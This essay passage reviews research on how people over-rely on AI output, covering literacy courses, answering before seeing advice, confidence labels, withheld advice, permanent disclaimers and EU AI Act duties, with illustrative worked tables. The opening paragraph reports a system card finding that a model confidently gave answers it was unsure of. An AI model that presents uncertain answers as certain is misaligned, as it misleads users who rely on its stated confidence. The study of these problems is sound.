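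Progress on one kind of honesty doesn't guarantee progress on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made slightly more false factual claims than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. That can happen when a model declines to answer less often, as o4-mini did in Kalai and colleagues' comparison. The card's table of contents lists tests of flawed results, overconfidence and lazy investigation, but no separate test of code summaries, so there is no obvious way to extend the comparison of code summaries to Opus 5.

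### Honest sentences that readers still misread

A report can admit a limit without helping the reader understand it. Each of these invented sentences would be an honest addition to the retail report:

| Sentence | What the manager can do with it |
|---|---|
| "The analysis may be subject to limitations." | Nothing, because it would be true of any analysis |
| "I did not adjust for prior purchase frequency." | Ask an analyst, if she realises that it matters |
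| "The discounts may have gone to customers who would have stayed anyway, so they may have had no effect. Compare how often each group bought before the spring." | Request the comparison before she plans a national scheme |

The second sentence would be enough for an analyst, but the manager could easily take it for a technical footnote. The third is longer because it connects the omission to her decision.

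OpenAI's confession reward depends on whether the model listed its objectives, judged its compliance accurately and disclosed its uncertainties. The second disclosure for the retail report could score well on all three. A grader would need to know something about the reader to prefer the third. The reported accuracy of confessions doesn't measure what people did after reading them. Kirchner and colleagues tested people, but asked them only whether a solution was correct. A comparable test for the retail report would show managers the different disclosures and record how many still approved the national scheme.

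## Training readers and changing what they see

A firm that buys its model from someone else can't change how the model writes. It can teach its managers to read the output better, or change what they see before they decide. Many studies of these methods measure only how often people accept wrong output, and that number can fall even if no one gets better at telling right output from wrong.

### Stricter readers and better readers

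The reader in the opening example accepted 63 of 70 right answers and 21 of 30 wrong ones. Suppose two courses each cut the number of wrong answers she accepts from 21 to 15.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 72 | 0.76 |
| After course A | 54 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 69 | 0.74 |
| After course B | 63 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 78 | 1.28 |

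Both courses reduce over-reliance from 70% to 50%. But after course A, the reader also rejects nine more right answers, so she makes more mistakes overall than before. Course A could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Course B helps regardless of how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The last column is a measure from signal detection theory, called d-prime:

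$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of right answers accepted, $F$ is the share of wrong answers accepted, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Under the usual assumptions, d′ stays the same when a reader becomes stricter about every answer and rises only when she gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment in which Irons and colleagues had people check details from science articles looks different when measured by d′. People who saw a model's explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong details, against 19% for people who saw passages from the article. But they also accepted about 98% of the right ones, against 84%. If exactly 30% of the details were wrong, d′ was about 1.8 with explanations, 1.9 with passages and 2.0 with the full article. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept any detail, with little loss in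 their ability to tell right details from wrong ones. Explanations were still the worst aid for catching errors, but stricter habits might make up much of the difference.

### Lessons about AI in general

The easiest kind of teaching to provide explains how models work and where they fail. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people role-played the training of a language model. Afterwards, the 141 people in this group rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in a comparison group. The difference was more than half a standard deviation. Trust fell by 0.43 points in the first group and 0.37 in the second, perhaps because both sessions discussed AI's limitations. The role-play made people feel more knowledgeable, but it lowered their trust only slightly more than the comparison session did. Trust ratings are also a poor guide to what people do.

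In *Short-Term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly chose some high-school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved mathematics puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. However, students who had read it ignored more of the right recommendations.

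An earlier experiment by Chiang and Yin (2022), *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, suggests that the content of a lesson matters. It predates ChatGPT and used a model that made predictions. Some people received no tutorial. The others received tutorials that differed in whether they were interactive and whether they covered machine learning in general or the particular model in use. After an interactive tutorial about that model, people who were good at the task relied on the model less in cases where they could do better than it. People who were poor at the task relied on it just as much whichever tutorial they had.

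That pattern makes sense, because people can learn in a lesson that a model makes mistakes but still need some ability of their own to find them. It also means that a class average could hide a real benefit for some students.

At least one result for general teaching is encouraging. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a model in a science task. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Puppart and Aru's result, because regulating use covers more than accepting or rejecting an answer.

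Ibrahim and colleagues argue for lessons that correct specific misconceptions, such as the belief that a model's explanation shows how it reached its answer. They also want developers to translate test scores into plain statements of expected performance, because few people know what 85% on MMLU implies for their own questions. Chiang and Yin's result gives some support to teaching people about the model they are using. Chiang and Yin, like Puppart and Aru, tested people in the same session as the lesson, so neither experiment can show whether any effect lasts a week.

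### What a correlation with AI literacy can show

Surveys often find that people who know more about AI use it differently, but this doesn't show that teaching other people about AI would change how they use it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) predicts that students with more AI literacy will use AI as much as other students but check and question it more.

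Fernandes and colleagues reported less hopeful results in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*. In their first study, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the law-school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. People with higher AI literacy judged their scores less accurately, and those with more technical knowledge were more confident. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

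Confident people may be more likely to take lessons about AI, so this isn't evidence that the lessons make people overconfident. In an invented example, 100 people are confident by temperament and 100 are cautious, and a lesson reduces the overestimate of anyone who takes it by two points. If the confident people are much keener to take it, those who took the lesson could still have a larger average overestimate than those who didn't.

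| | Took the lesson | Overestimate | Did not take it | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident people | 80 | 4 points | 20 | 6 points |
| Cautious people | 20 | 0 points | 80 | 2 points |
| Everyone | 100 | 3.2 points | 100 | 2.8 points |

In a survey, people who took the lesson would overestimate themselves more than people who didn't, even though the lesson helped everyone who took it. AI literacy questionnaires that ask people to rate themselves add another problem, because someone who overrates her knowledge of AI may well overrate her test score too, even if she never took a lesson.

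The correlation is also compatible with real harm, since a little technical knowledge could make people too sure of themselves. Only a trial that assigns the teaching at random can separate these possibilities. (Self-assessment is also a different outcome from over-reliance, because a person can misjudge her total score and still reject the right answers to reject.)

Still, the finding suggests that a firm that uses a questionnaire to pick its most AI-literate staff to check output alone might be choosing the people least aware of how well they are doing.

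### Practice with feedback, and knowledge of the field

In the second kind of teaching, people judge particular outputs and then learn which were right. In the experiments on repeated advice, whether people adjusted to an adviser's record depended on feedback, and Shaw and Nave's participants became more selective when they received feedback and payment together. This is some evidence that people can learn to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but it comes from practice on the same kind of puzzle in the same session.

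Training staff this way is difficult because good models rarely fail during training. If a model is right 90% of the time, about a third of trainees ($0.9^{10}$, or 35%) would see no errors in a ten-example session, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest they would then be more likely to follow the model's first mistake. A trainer would need 29 examples to have a 95% chance of showing a trainee at least one error, and many more to show which kinds of question produce errors.

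The trainer could instead choose examples so that half are wrong. That gives people plenty of errors to learn from, but anyone who assumes the session is typical will expect far too many errors at work and reject good output. Telling people the real error rate might prevent this. The training can also go out of date, because a replacement model may make different mistakes.

Evidence on the third kind, teaching people the field itself, is mostly indirect. People who know a field have a sense of what is plausible and what competent work would contain, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But experience wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain the result. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group, so it can't show what their course achieved.

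An hour spent learning to ask how the customers came to receive their discounts would cover the most expensive flaw in the manager's report, and she wouldn't need to become a statistician. Until somebody runs a trial, we can only guess whether she would remember such a narrow lesson and apply it to a report on something else. Virk and Liu's business users missed several flaws that took no technical knowledge to spot, which is a reason for caution.

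### Answering before looking

Changes in display don't require readers to remember anything. The best-known is cognitive forcing, which adds a step before the reader can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Each version was meant to make people think about the suggestion and its explanation instead of relying on their general impression of the AI's competence.

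Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary displays that showed the suggestion and an explanation together, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The method may also be least useful to those who most need it, because people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

People who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study, where people answered alone first, each extra point of confidence in their own answer on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This protects correct answers only if people are more confident in them than in wrong ones. When confidence has little to do with accuracy, answering first mainly makes people reluctant to change their answers, whether right or wrong.

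The same study shows that people can lose accuracy by sticking with their own answers. Seeing the AI's answers raised their accuracy only to about 50%, although the screen displayed the AI's past accuracy of about 76%. If the AI did roughly as well on these puzzles, people would have got far more of them right by always following it.

Most researchers also have participants answer first in order to measure the AI's influence, so these participants may resist wrong output more than people do in ordinary use, where the report arrives before the reader has thought about the question. Before opening the report, the retail manager could write down how much she expects discounts to raise retention and what would have to be true for her to believe the report. If she wrote "2 or 3 points" and then read "8 points", she would at least have a reason to question the figure.

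### Confidence labels and source icons

A display can also try to indicate which answers deserve doubt, using labels, percentages or source links that researchers call factuality indicators. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly.

Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers came with no indicator, and others came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, or source icons plus a sentence expressing high or low confidence. People then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

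| Comparison, among people who saw a confidence indicator | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence shown | 3.77 |
| Low confidence shown | 3.62 |
| Answer right | 3.77 |
| Answer wrong | 3.62 |

A "high" confidence indicator raised the rating by 0.15 of a point, about as much as being right did. The researchers assigned the indicators without regard to whether the answer was right, so they could not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. If "high" had always gone with right answers and "low" with wrong ones, the two effects would have added up to a gap of roughly 0.3 points between right and wrong answers. That is twice the gap without help, but still only a third of a standard deviation.

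One reason for the small effect may be that people interpret the number differently. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some thought 85% confidence meant an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate or matched its source. Several switched between meanings within a single interview. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. A reader who believes this will check less even when the number is accurate.

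The differences between indicators disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. This is only a weak objection to indicators, because they are meant to help before the truth is known. One effect did last. When the answer was wrong, trust fell more if the indicator had shown high confidence than if it had shown low confidence. The researchers suggest that cautious indicators may be safer. But an indicator deliberately set too low would, like course A, lead people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

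These were ratings of a screenshot, and nobody had to make a decision based on it. Cohen and colleagues did measure decisions, and they showed some people the AI's probability for every option. This did not improve accuracy on the law-school questions. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the probabilities scored 60.5%, the highest of any display, but the differences between displays could easily be due to chance. They also rated the probabilities as clearer than the other kinds of help.

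A simple rule used the same probabilities better. It accepted the AI's answer when the AI's top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's own. Applied afterwards to the puzzle results, it would have scored 69.5%. The gain came entirely from accepting right answers that people had rejected. Agreement with the AI's right answers rose from 75.8% to 95.0%, which outweighed a fall in recovery from its wrong ones, from 37.5% to 31.2%. The researchers calculated this from existing answers, and people might behave differently if a program made some of their decisions.

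### Withholding some of the advice

A model can decline to answer when it is unsure, instead of labelling its answer as doubtful. Suppose it would get 80 of 100 questions right, but it declines the 20 it is least sure of, 12 of which it would have got wrong. Of the 80 answers it still gives, 72 are right, or 90%. A reader who follows those answers and works out the other 20 alone will beat the 80 she would have got by following the model on every question only if she gets more than 8 of the 20 right. If she gets 15 right, her total is 87, and if she gets 5 right, it is 77.

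That calculation depends on the reader's actual knowledge, but Wolczynski and colleagues studied a separate effect that depends on how expert she feels. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions, answering each one before seeing an AI's advice. One group saw "No advice available" instead of the advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

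| How expert people felt | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding some advice seems to have kept self-described experts willing to accept the rest. When their first answer was poor, they accepted advice at similar rates in both groups before any was withheld, at 61% and 57%. Acceptance then rose slightly to 67% in the group that had some advice withheld and fell to 41% in the group that didn't. The small drop among everyone else could be chance, but the difference between self-described experts and everyone else was statistically significant. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded, so the effect would apply equally to real specialists and people who only think they are specialists.

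The researchers argue that the effort of weighing advice explains this. If so, people who felt expert should have found the task less of a burden with gaps in the advice, and they did. They rated their mental burden at 2.1 on a five-point scale with gaps and 2.6 without, while the others reported no change. But the researchers estimate that lower burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point rise in acceptance. Their model also found almost no direct effect of withholding advice, but it estimated one figure for both kinds of reader, whose opposite responses could cancel out. They also measured burden at the end, when people already knew how often they had gone along with the AI. Burden probably explains part of the rise, but most of it remains unexplained.

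People accepted the AI's advice more often in the experiment, but the advice was always suitable, so the experiment couldn't test whether they had become better at telling good advice from bad. The increase was larger when people's first answer was poor than when it was already good, which hints that the extra acceptance came where it was more useful, but neither increase was statistically significant on its own. With a model that makes mistakes, the same willingness to accept advice could do harm. If 80 of 100 recommendations were right and people accepted right and wrong ones at the same rate, a rise in acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3% would mean about 12 more right recommendations accepted and 3 more wrong ones.

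A firm would have to decide whom it was designing for. Gaps in the tool's advice might help a senior analyst who has begun to ignore it, but they might also leave a new colleague without help she would have used well.

### Warnings that never change

Many chat products carry a permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes. Such a notice is true of every output, which limits what it can do. If $W$ is a warning that appears whether the answer is right or wrong, then $P(W\mid\text{right})$ and $P(W\mid\text{wrong})$ both equal 1, and Bayes' rule gives

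$$P(\text{right}\mid W)=P(\text{right})$$

The warning can correct a reader who believed the model never failed. A reader who already knew it could fail learns nothing from the warning about the answer on the screen. The warning can help that reader tell right answers from wrong ones only by prompting a check the reader is able to carry out.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer and two other ways of presenting a model's advice. In a randomised experiment, 400 people answered law-school logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures, first alone and then with advice. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires accepting correct advice. In some conditions, people even grew more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. Warnings therefore seem to change mostly how much advice people accept.

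Whatever effect disclaimers have may not last. The people in this experiment saw the disclaimer for one session, while an office worker sees the same line every day. Wolczynski and colleagues review research on software that advises clinicians, where a high volume of recommendations leads to "alert fatigue" and clinicians accept far fewer of them. A permanent notice at the bottom of a screen is easier to ignore than an alert. Virk and Liu's business users saw a highlighted warning with every analysis and still missed serious flaws, but the study had no comparison group without the warning, so it can't show whether they would otherwise have missed more.

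A warning about a specific output avoids the problem in the formula if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. One example is "The model did not compare the two groups' earlier purchases," which also shows the manager which check to request.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers staff training in Article 4 and automation bias in Article 14. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote Article 4 and postponed Article 14.

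Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 to organisations that develop AI systems and to "deployers". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 4 originally required both groups to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", suited to people's knowledge and experience and to the setting in which they use AI, but they don't have to guarantee a specific level in any individual. The European Union cites the burden on firms, particularly small ones, as a reason for the change.

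The duty therefore concerns effort, and a firm might meet it with a short text like the one Puppart and Aru tested, regardless of how its staff then handled wrong output. The duty covers staff and others "dealing with the operation and use of AI systems". That plainly includes an analyst who runs the model, but it may not include a manager who only receives the finished report, even though she decides on the national scheme.

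Article 14 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The recitals that explain the 2026 amendments mention no change to this wording. But the article will now apply only from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under EU product-safety law. For the second group, the European Commission may also limit the requirement where product law already gives equal protection.

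The rules won't apply to most systems on the market before those dates unless their design changes significantly, though developers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An analysis of retail discounts is unlikely to count as high-risk. Where Article 14 applies, it requires appropriate interface tools but doesn't specify any, so a developer could try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual, a confidence display or a screen that prompts overseers for their own answer first.
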